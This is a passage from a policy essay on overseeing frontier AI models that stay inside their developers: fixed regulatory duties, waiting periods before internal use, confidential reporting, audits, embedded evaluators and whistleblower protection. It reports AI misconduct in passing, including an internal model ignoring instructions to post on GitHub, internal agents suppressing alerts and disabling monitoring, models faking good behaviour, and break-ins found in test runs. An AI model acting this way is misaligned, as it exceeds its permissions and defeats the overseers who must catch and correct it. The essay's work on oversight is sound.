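| Documents for downstream users | Public | For customers | For each partner's use | None |

The first eight duties are fixed, although two of them vary in what they cover. Only the last two are adjustable.

Notice is fixed because a regulator cannot check a model it has never heard of, and the fewer people outside the company who use Kestrel, the fewer other ways the regulator has to learn about it. Whistleblower protection matters more under narrow release for the same reason. If Kestrel never leaves the company, its employees may be the only people who could report a problem. METR wants much stronger whistleblower protection to give the public some assurance that companies follow their own policies.

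A risk assessment has to come before internal use because that use often starts well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An assessment due at release would have missed that period.

Companies also use unreleased models for work that their own safety depends on. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* gives the examples of writing security-critical code and analysing safety test results. Its author reviewed public materials and worried that companies left most of this work unmonitored. OpenAI, at least, was monitoring most internal use of its coding agents by July 2026. Kestrel's public filters would not examine any of this work, so the duty to monitor it is the same in every column.

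### The hard cells

Once the company openly releases a version of Kestrel, its duty to secure weights covers only the versions it has kept back. This is not an exception to the test, because publication widens release rather than narrowing it.

This gives developers an awkward incentive to publish the weights, because doing so could end an expensive duty. In Kestrel's case, publication would give everyone access to a strong hacking tool that one thief might otherwise have stolen. The regulator should therefore look at the capability tests before publication, while the company can still choose another mode.

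Filters and account checks do not protect a model once its weights are openly released, so tests of misuse safeguards should measure how much effort it takes to remove Kestrel's refusals. If testers can remove them for a few hundred dollars, the regulator should assume that the refusals would stop almost none of the harm a determined attacker could do.

Partner-only release is usually safer than a public service because it has far fewer users, even though some partners, such as cyber defenders, may need the filters off. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. A public service with a million users would have ten attackers, and filters that stopped 90% of their attempts would leave the equivalent of one attacker. Fifty partners with 100 users each would have an expected 0.05 attackers, so the risk with no filters would be a twentieth as large. These invented figures assume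 that vetting is no better than chance at excluding attackers, but also that only the partners' staff can log in. The regulator should therefore replace some filter tests with tests of vetting and account security.

If Kestrel stays inside the company, testing customer safeguards serves no purpose. Its 2,000 internal users could still misuse it, so the company should test the limits on those users as part of its risk assessment for internal use. Test results for an unused public filter should not satisfy that duty.

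If the company offers Kestrel to the public and also gives some partners a version with fewer filters, it owes what both columns require.

### How demanding a fixed duty should be

A duty that is fixed across release modes can still set a standard that rises with capability. A regulator might require SL3 for Kestrel and SL4 for a successor that could run a whole cyberattack alone. Each level would apply regardless of how many customers the model had, even if it had none.

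The standard can also fall as a model ages and open models catch up, but adding a new filter would not justify lowering it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes principles for US legislation that include a rising standard of this kind. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators stop the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold if its safety has not improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests no threshold values and leaves the hardest task, setting them, to a qualified agency.

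A company cannot install custom security hardware in the week after a test shows the need for it. The regulator should therefore set the standard for the model that the company expects to have next, and use tests of the current model to correct that forecast.

### Proposals for new fixed duties

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 deal with the risk from a company using its newest models in its own research. Filters on a public service don't reduce that risk, so a duty to address it would be fixed under the test.

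| Proposal | What the company would have to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Wang (November) | Wait 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before using a new model internally | Delays internal work |
| Amodei (November) | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | Delays capability research |
| AI Futures Project (August) | Keep to a nine-month lag for models used in AI research | Leaves researchers with much older tools |
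| Americans for Responsible Innovation (blueprint dated August, press coverage in October) | Report regularly on how far it has automated its research | Takes staff time and creates sensitive records |

Wang's waiting period is the broadest restriction on what staff may do, because it applies to internal use in general. It would give the company a chance to look for problems before thousands of people and automated systems depend on the model. Waiting ten days would delay the company's work only slightly, but it leaves little time to investigate any problems found.

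Amodei's version restricts only research that advances the next frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use a model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

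How much research a company loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much better the model is. If the model would let the company do 20% more research a day, the company loses about three days of research at the old pace by waiting 14 days, and 18 days by waiting 90. If the model would double the pace, the company loses 90 days of research by waiting 90 days. The company therefore loses the most by waiting after a large jump in capability, which is also when it has the most to learn about the model.

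Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement took off, it would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 90 days would add about a year and a half. He is right that the shorter wait would do little to slow the overall process. It might still reveal a serious fault in one model, but Anthropic took more than three months to discover its earliest break-ins of 2026, so two weeks without finding a fault would be weak evidence of safety.

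The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to slow the whole process. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. It described its ideas for domestic regulation as tentative, the product of less than a week's work. The group's nine-month lag is a much heavier obligation than a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 finding that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that range still holds, a company under a nine-month lag might have to use research tools that are no better for some tasks than those anyone can download.

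If a lag covered only a company's own models, its researchers could use a competitor's newer public model instead. The lag would therefore have to cover every model used in frontier research.

One objection is that a lag for American companies would help China overtake them. Lifland and colleagues reply that the lag would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This seems partly right, given how heavily some Chinese developers rely on distillation. But the effect would weaken as those developers did more of their own research, and nobody knows how soon they might do so.

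*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes adding a reporting duty instead of a delay. Companies would send the federal government confidential quarterly disclosures about the automation of AI research, which would rely on figures an auditor could check and describe how people oversee the automated work. They would also have to disclose any material change within four business days. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the plan in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, as a federal task force was working out the government's relationship with developers.

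This is the cheapest of the four proposals and probably the easiest to justify as a fixed duty now. The government would learn when automation was moving faster than its review of safety standards, though the proposal would not stop a dangerous project. California's quarterly summaries cover risks from internal use, and the new figures would add the share of research done by models. Their value would depend on how a material change was defined. If the company could choose its own definition, it might wait until the end of the quarter to report that this share had risen from 26% to 50%.

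*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* offers the more radical alternative of giving competitors access to a company's internal models. A company would then gain less from building a private research tool and might invest less in one. Outsiders could also test the models, and no single company could easily stay far ahead.

However, this would create risks that internal use avoids, because competitors could distil the model and their staff could misuse it. It would also conflict with the SL5 Standard, which puts internal use on a network with no outside connections. Sharing test results with a regulator would provide some of the same benefits at much less risk, though it would not weaken the incentive to race.

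### Burdens on research and on small developers

Companies learn what is wrong with a model partly by using it internally. OpenAI, for example, used its long-running model internally and found failures that its existing evaluations had missed. A waiting period that banned all internal use would have delayed these discoveries.

The best reply is to allow small, closely monitored trials during the wait. Amodei's exemption for safety work does something similar, but it needs a clear boundary. A tool that finds errors in training code helps both safety and capability researchers, and the company would have a reason to call such work safety research. During the wait, a regulator could limit the number of users and the computing power, which are easier to check than a project's purpose.

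Fixed duties also take people away from other work. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. A company with 50 employees could not do that. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take up 1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 0.01% if it were $50 billion.

Amodei would therefore apply his rules only to frontier companies. That is reasonable for quarterly reports and formal audits, which cost a small company proportionately more, but less reasonable for weight security. A small company with a very capable model may be easier to steal from than a large one, and its low revenue would not deter a thief. A regulator could excuse a small developer from much of the paperwork while still requiring it to protect a model that had scored high on tests of dangerous capabilities.

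Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describes a broader worry about licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He thinks no single agency could understand all the risks of such a general technology, and that a licensing body would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure. He also rejects leaving AI unregulated, and wants the private sector to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

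His objection does not apply to most of the ten duties, which require a developer to test, protect, monitor and report without first asking permission. It is stronger against proposals to let an agency block training or internal use. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's October draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval, and only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These limits protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But there is rarely proof of imminent deaths when weights are stolen, so the government would still need ordinary security duties that apply without a court order.

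### Compute thresholds that catch harmless models

A model can take a lot of computing power to train without being dangerous. If a law bases every duty on training compute, the developer of a harmless model may have to pay for the same security as the developer of a strong hacking tool.

Measuring capability directly would avoid some of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a US executive order that directs national security officials to set a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to models that meet the benchmark, called "covered frontier models", for up to 30 days before first releasing them.

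This approach would suit Kestrel better than California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which Kestrel falls below despite its skill at hacking. But nobody can run the benchmark before a model exists, so it gives no notice before training. It also does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and a review timed to release would miss a model that stays inside the company.

The two triggers work better in sequence. The compute trigger can require early notice and capability tests, which cost little compared with a frontier training run. The test results can then determine how much security and monitoring the developer needs. The developer of a harmless model would face a short delay and some test costs, but would not have to build an SL4 facility for it.

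### Secrecy

Reports to a regulator can leak. A detailed account of how a company automates its research might reveal techniques worth stealing, and a list of unfixed security flaws would help a thief. METR accepts that transparency can conflict with security, and asks companies to disclose their policies and their models' dangerous capabilities without sharing everything about the models.

Too much secrecy also has drawbacks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to publish information about research automation so that outside experts can model the trend and study its effects. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Semafor's *View* reports that AI safety advocates criticised the decision, and observes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. But it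 also says there is a case for keeping some cyber findings private, because they could help attackers as well as defenders.

A regulator can divide the information by what a thief could do with it. The share of research that models carry out, the number of serious incidents and the date of the last audit would hardly help a thief. Network plans, unfixed flaws and the details of research methods should stay confidential. A company that wants to withhold a figure from the public should have to explain how someone could misuse it.

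### The gap between internal and public models

Regulation could also make some risks worse by delaying public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a model that has the wrong goals or serves a small group of people could pass that trait on to its successors while only the company can use it. By the time a regulator examines a later model for release, that model might be able to appear safe, and competition might make it very hard to hold back.

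The essay therefore argues that internal use is the better point to intervene. Public release also lets more people discover what a model can do, gives defenders access to it, and leaves less power with the company. The first version of Mythos entered internal use on 24 February and was still unreleased four months later, which the author thought was probably a mistake. The author would prefer companies to publicly release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research.

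This is a strong objection to duties that begin at release. Suppose a safety assessment takes 60 days. If the law requires it only before public release, the company's staff can use the model for those 60 days while the public cannot. If the law requires it before internal use, the assessment delays both groups and does not widen the gap between them. The objection is therefore much weaker against fixed duties that start before internal use.

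The author also lists the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 among the rules that may delay release. The EU Act's duties begin well before release for a model intended for the market, but it is unclear how far the Act covers other models, which could still give a company a reason to keep a model internal. California's public reporting requirement creates a similar but smaller incentive.

Releasing models before using them in research is harder to defend as a general rule. It would give competitors a new research tool and more outputs to distil, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. It would also increase outside misuse. The author thought the catastrophic risk from models at the level of Mythos was quite low, but accepted that the two dangers might conflict for later models. Early release seems sensible for a model that scores low on dangerous capability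 tests. A regulator could instead have outside researchers study a model like Kestrel before the company uses it to build a successor, although the author expects such limited access to provide only some of the benefits of release.

### The model, the company or the activity

A law also has to specify what triggers a duty. The trigger could be a property of the model, such as training compute; a property of the company, such as revenue; or an activity, such as using a model in AI research.

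Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues for reviewing developers instead of individual models. A frontier system's abilities come from its base model, the software around it and computing power, so a rule about one model can miss much of what makes the system capable. A rule about the company also avoids arguments over whether an update created a new model. However, it can be too broad, since a large company may train many small models that need no special protection.

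Rules based on activities most closely match the ways harm can happen. A company that offers a public service needs to test its filters, and one that lets agents work unsupervised needs to monitor them. But regulators have trouble seeing activities inside a company, and the company may dispute when they began. California's phrase "use it extensively internally" could lead to such a dispute because it is undefined.

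A workable law would probably attach some obligations to the company, some to the model and some to specific activities. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and a basic security programme suit the company as a whole because they depend on its staff and systems. Notice requirements, capability tests and the required level of weight security suit the model. The start of a large training run or of internal use can set the date for a risk assessment, and offering the model to others can trigger safeguard tests and user documentation.

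Under this approach, Kestrel would need a security programme and a reporting channel before training began. It would have to give notice of the planned run, and the results of its capability tests would determine how well it had to protect the weights. The risk assessment would be due before the 2,000 employees got access. If the company later opened a public service, it would also have to test its filters and write documents for customers. Those two duties would end if it closed the service, but the rest would remain in force.

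## Checking compliance when nothing has been released

If the company that built Kestrel keeps it in-house, eight of the company's duties stay in force, but the regulator loses most of the ordinary ways of noticing a breach. When a model is public, customers complain about it, journalists review it, and any researcher can buy access and probe it. For Kestrel, the regulator starts with only the company's word and must find a way to check it.

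To check compliance, a regulator can draw on confidential reports, public disclosures, outside audits, evaluators who work inside the company, and whistleblowers. The company writes the reports and disclosures, so their value depends heavily on what the regulator asks for.

### Questions worth asking

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information a regulator needs into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company's report would have to cover any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining the training systems, even if the public can use it too.

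Charnock and colleagues pick four questions, one from each category, that they think would reveal a lot with little burden on the company. The answers below are invented for Kestrel.

| Category | Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model differ from public ones in dangerous fields? | It is an incremental improvement. | It solved 41 of 60 hacking tasks, and our best public model solved 18. Biology scores were level. |
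| Usage | What share of changes to the training code does a human expert review, and how? | Engineers stay in the loop. | An expert reads 70% line by line. Another model screens the rest, and we list the systems affected. |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply to internal use? | We have industry-leading monitoring. | Monitors cover 94% of sessions and caught 45 of 50 planted violations. The other 6% run on an older cluster. |
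| Governance | Which behaviours do you watch for, and what do you do about them? | We escalate concerns as appropriate. | Any attempt to reach an outside network alerts the duty engineer, who must explain it within 30 minutes or stop the model. |

The good answers, unlike the poor ones, are specific enough that an inspector with access to the company's records could find any of them to be false.

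Numbers alone are not enough, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues accept staff surveys but also suggest comparing people, models and mixed teams on matched tasks. This takes more effort but doesn't rely on people's impressions of how much faster they work.

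Delaney and colleagues also want companies to turn the facts into a safety case that covers means, motive and opportunity, separately for a model that misbehaves by itself and for a rogue insider. Kestrel can exploit serious software flaws, so its developer could hardly argue that the model lacks the means. The developer would have to show that Kestrel is not inclined to cause harm, or that access limits and monitoring would stop it. Delaney and colleagues consider arguments from opportunity strongest when people regularly test the controls by attacking them. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

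They ask companies to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any missing evidence. Without an explanation, a regulator can't tell whether a company skipped a test because it considered the test irrelevant or because it feared the result.

Their standard needs care where it would let a company argue that its internal use adds little risk compared with publicly available AI. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may use a similar argument to excuse weak governance by pointing to a competitor's. The public baseline can also rise. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last public one and the company then releases it, eight consecutive reports could each describe a small increase while the risk more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). A regulator should therefore also ask how the risk compares with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

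### Who reads the confidential reports

In California, large developers send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal for filing them, which the public can also use to report critical safety incidents. According to Transformer, a single AI Science Advisor reviews the assessments and can alert the attorney general to an alarming one, but cannot force the company to act.

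If eight companies filed every quarter, the adviser would have 32 reports a year, or about eight working days for each. That is enough time to read a report closely and compare it with the previous one, but the adviser could not establish whether it is true without the power to demand the logs behind it. A power to require documents would probably help more than a second adviser.

The public sees very little of this. The internal-use summaries are confidential, and CalMatters (2025) reports that public-records requests can't be used to obtain incident reports. Legislators and the governor receive them, possibly with trade secrets redacted, and from 2027 Cal OES will produce a report on the incidents. The statute's text on CounselStack requires companies to state whether an incident involved internal use, so Cal OES could at least publish the number that did.

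A confidential report commits the company to a written account that investigators can later compare with events. Charnock and colleagues think this leaves developers with only weak incentives to mislead. But according to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so the law deters deliberate lies more than overly optimistic reports.

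California has used other laws when something went wrong. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling it one of 80 known incidents. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the true extent of its violations. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. A lawsuit may uncover documents that the adviser could not demand, but this one came four months after the attack, which the victim had already made public.

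### The six weeks of Mythos Preview

A quarterly report can miss a model's internal use entirely. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks later. Suppose reports fall due every T weeks, and a shorter period of internal use, lasting d weeks, starts at a random point in the cycle. The chance that no report falls due during that period is

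1 − d/T

With d = 6 and T = 13, a quarterly schedule would miss a six-week period with probability 7/13, or about 54%. It would miss a three-week period about 77% of the time, but it could not miss a six-month period of internal use like GPT-4's. Delaney and colleagues observe that the internal-only period has become shorter since GPT-4, which makes a quarterly schedule less suitable on its own.

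Internal use may not start at a random point in the reporting cycle, because the company decides when its staff get a model and California lets it propose its own reporting schedule. If Anthropic's reports had been due at the end of each calendar quarter, one would have been due on 31 March, five weeks into internal use. If they had been due in mid-February and mid-May, the next would have come more than five weeks after the announcement. Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic filed. According to METR, Anthropic's public Risk Report of February made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not cover Mythos Preview.

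Event-based reporting would remove this dependence on the calendar. Delaney and colleagues want a full update within 14 days of any change that significantly invalidates the company's previous safety case, such as internal use of a much more capable model. The deadline for Mythos Preview would have been 10 March, four weeks before its announcement. Anthropic would have had material for an update, because it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before wide internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, so that companies would still have to report after a long series of small changes.

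However, the company would usually decide whether a change was significant. Delaney and colleagues would exempt minor changes, such as adding a single tool to a model the company has already assessed. This would avoid a lot of unnecessary paperwork, but a single tool might connect the model to the internet. Charnock and colleagues also worry that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports.

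A regulator could leave less to the company's judgement by naming in advance the events that require a report. These might include the first use of a newly pre-trained model by staff outside the team that built it, the first everyday tool built on a helpful-only version, and any new permission for a model to change training code or reach the internet. The company could send a one-page notice on the day of the event and the full report within two weeks.

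### What publication adds

A public disclosure has many more readers than a confidential report, so a competitor, an academic or one of the company's own engineers may notice an error that a lone adviser would miss. Developers often put such information in a system card, the technical document they publish with a new model, but a model that is never released may not get one. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour separate, regular public reports, with sensitive details going only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

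Delaney and colleagues would describe staff vetting and monitoring in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use a public description as a guide.

Companies can also choose what to publicise and when. According to Transformer, at least ten weeks passed before OpenAI disclosed that its internal model had ignored instructions and made an unauthorised post on GitHub. In the meantime, the company celebrated the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning any misbehaviour.

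Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company may look less hard for faults if it has to publish what it finds. A regulator can reduce this effect by requiring the company to search its logs at set intervals and report how it searched as well as what it found.

### What an audit tests

The audits that Illinois's SB 315 will require from 2028 check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. They can still show that the company puts its published plan into practice. They also force the company to keep records, since an auditor can't confirm a control without evidence that it was used.

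But an audit of this kind favours vague plans. Suppose one company promises to review alerts "regularly" and does so once a month, while another promises to review every alert within 30 minutes and manages it 97% of the time. The first company passes and the second has breached its plan, although the second is much safer. A regulator could set minimum standards, or ask the auditor for a separate opinion on whether the plan would work.

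METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to this. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures would have had no reason to reach either judgement.

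METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the Risk Report, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

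That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can protect secrets. A law could let the company redact the public version while requiring the auditor to give the regulator the complete one.

Auditors also need complete records, because serious misbehaviour may be very rare. Anthropic found break-ins at real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have needed to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. An audit that relies on small random samples would therefore very likely miss such cases. The auditor has to search all the records with automated tools, then read the runs the tools flag.

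Even a willing company may not hand over everything at first. METR and Redwood Research initially planned to spend two days at OpenAI reviewing the Hugging Face incident. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the transcripts with a separate record, such as the company's server logs of computing time.

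Audits that include tests of the model are also limited because it is very difficult to make the results informative beyond the settings of the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evidence from actual use eventually corrects a misleading test of a public model, but for an unreleased model that evidence comes only from the company's own logs. With the company's permission, outside specialists can also attack its internal safeguards to find out whether they work as described.

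### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who stay at a company for months can watch decisions as they happen and follow up on things that nobody thought to put in a report. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Both companies had begun doing this by the end of November.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
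|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Unsettled when Anthropic named it | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Risks, with nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto over the published risk analysis |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert controls | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential material |
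| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, then its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Findings for the company and the public |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced METR's placement at the company on 15 October and also supplied hardware and desks. By this account, the arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised. McCandlish describes METR's heavily redacted assessment as separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment, so those redactions do not show how much the public will learn from the new arrangement.

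OpenAI's four evaluators, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, have narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. This seems right, since an ordinary employee can talk to a colleague without asking first.

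Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that monitoring was off for a weekend, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement. A regulator that read about a refusal would know what to ask about.

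Control over publication was in dispute before these agreements. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although Anthropic seemed to soften its position within days. Anthropic replied that this was not accurate for all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it only wanted to redact confidential information.

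Evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. When the two companies announced the group, Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty might still do honest work, but Accenture has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic.

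METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it free access to their models. But METR and Redwood acknowledged that, while drafting and redacting their report on Hugging Face, they thought about the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. A company that can end access has some influence even over unpaid evaluators. A legal right of entry would remove much of that influence, and the law could require evaluators to report serious findings to the regulator as well as to the company.

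### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal something the regulator did not know to ask about, such as an unreported model or a disabled monitor. But the employee may be mistaken or may have seen only part of what happened. Strong security makes partial knowledge more common, because restricting each employee's access to protect research secrets also limits what they can report. A regulator should therefore treat a tip as a reason to inspect particular records.

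People will come forward only if they think it is safe. According to the Assembly analysis, changes to SB 53 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Contractors do a lot of AI companies' work, including on the platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running. They can still report a critical safety incident through Cal OES's public portal, but SB 53 does not protect them from losing their jobs for it.

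OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If so, the dismissals could make OpenAI's embedded evaluators less effective, even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees need a protected way to contact the regulator directly, so that they don't have to judge whether a conversation with an evaluator might break company policy.

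### Signs that the checks are failing

Some warning signs are visible even to a regulator that cannot yet enter the building.

| Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The company discloses an incident weeks or months late | The dates when staff first noticed it, when managers knew, and when the company decided to publish |
| The company says it does not use a model "extensively", a term the law leaves undefined | Numbers of users, computing time, tasks and permissions |
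| An audit finds full compliance with the company's own plan | An example of conduct that would have failed the audit |
| A report repeats the last one although the company has a new model | Test results for both models and the reasons the old safety case still applies |
| A type of evidence disappears from the reports | The results, or an explanation of why the test no longer matters |
| The company reports no incidents | The share of logs it searched, the method, and how many planted violations the search found |

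The last sign is easy to mistake for good news, because a company whose monitors have stopped working may receive no alerts, just like one whose models behave perfectly. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's lawsuit says OpenAI reported in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The regulator can check a developer's report against sources that different people control. Suppose Kestrel's developer reports that 2,000 employees use the model and that monitors cover 94% of their sessions. A contractor then tells the regulator that her team has used Kestrel since March without monitoring. The regulator can ask for the access list and the server records for March, and have the auditor compare them with the monitored sessions. If the contractor's team is missing from the company's count, the regulator has found a false report, even though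 the model has not been released.
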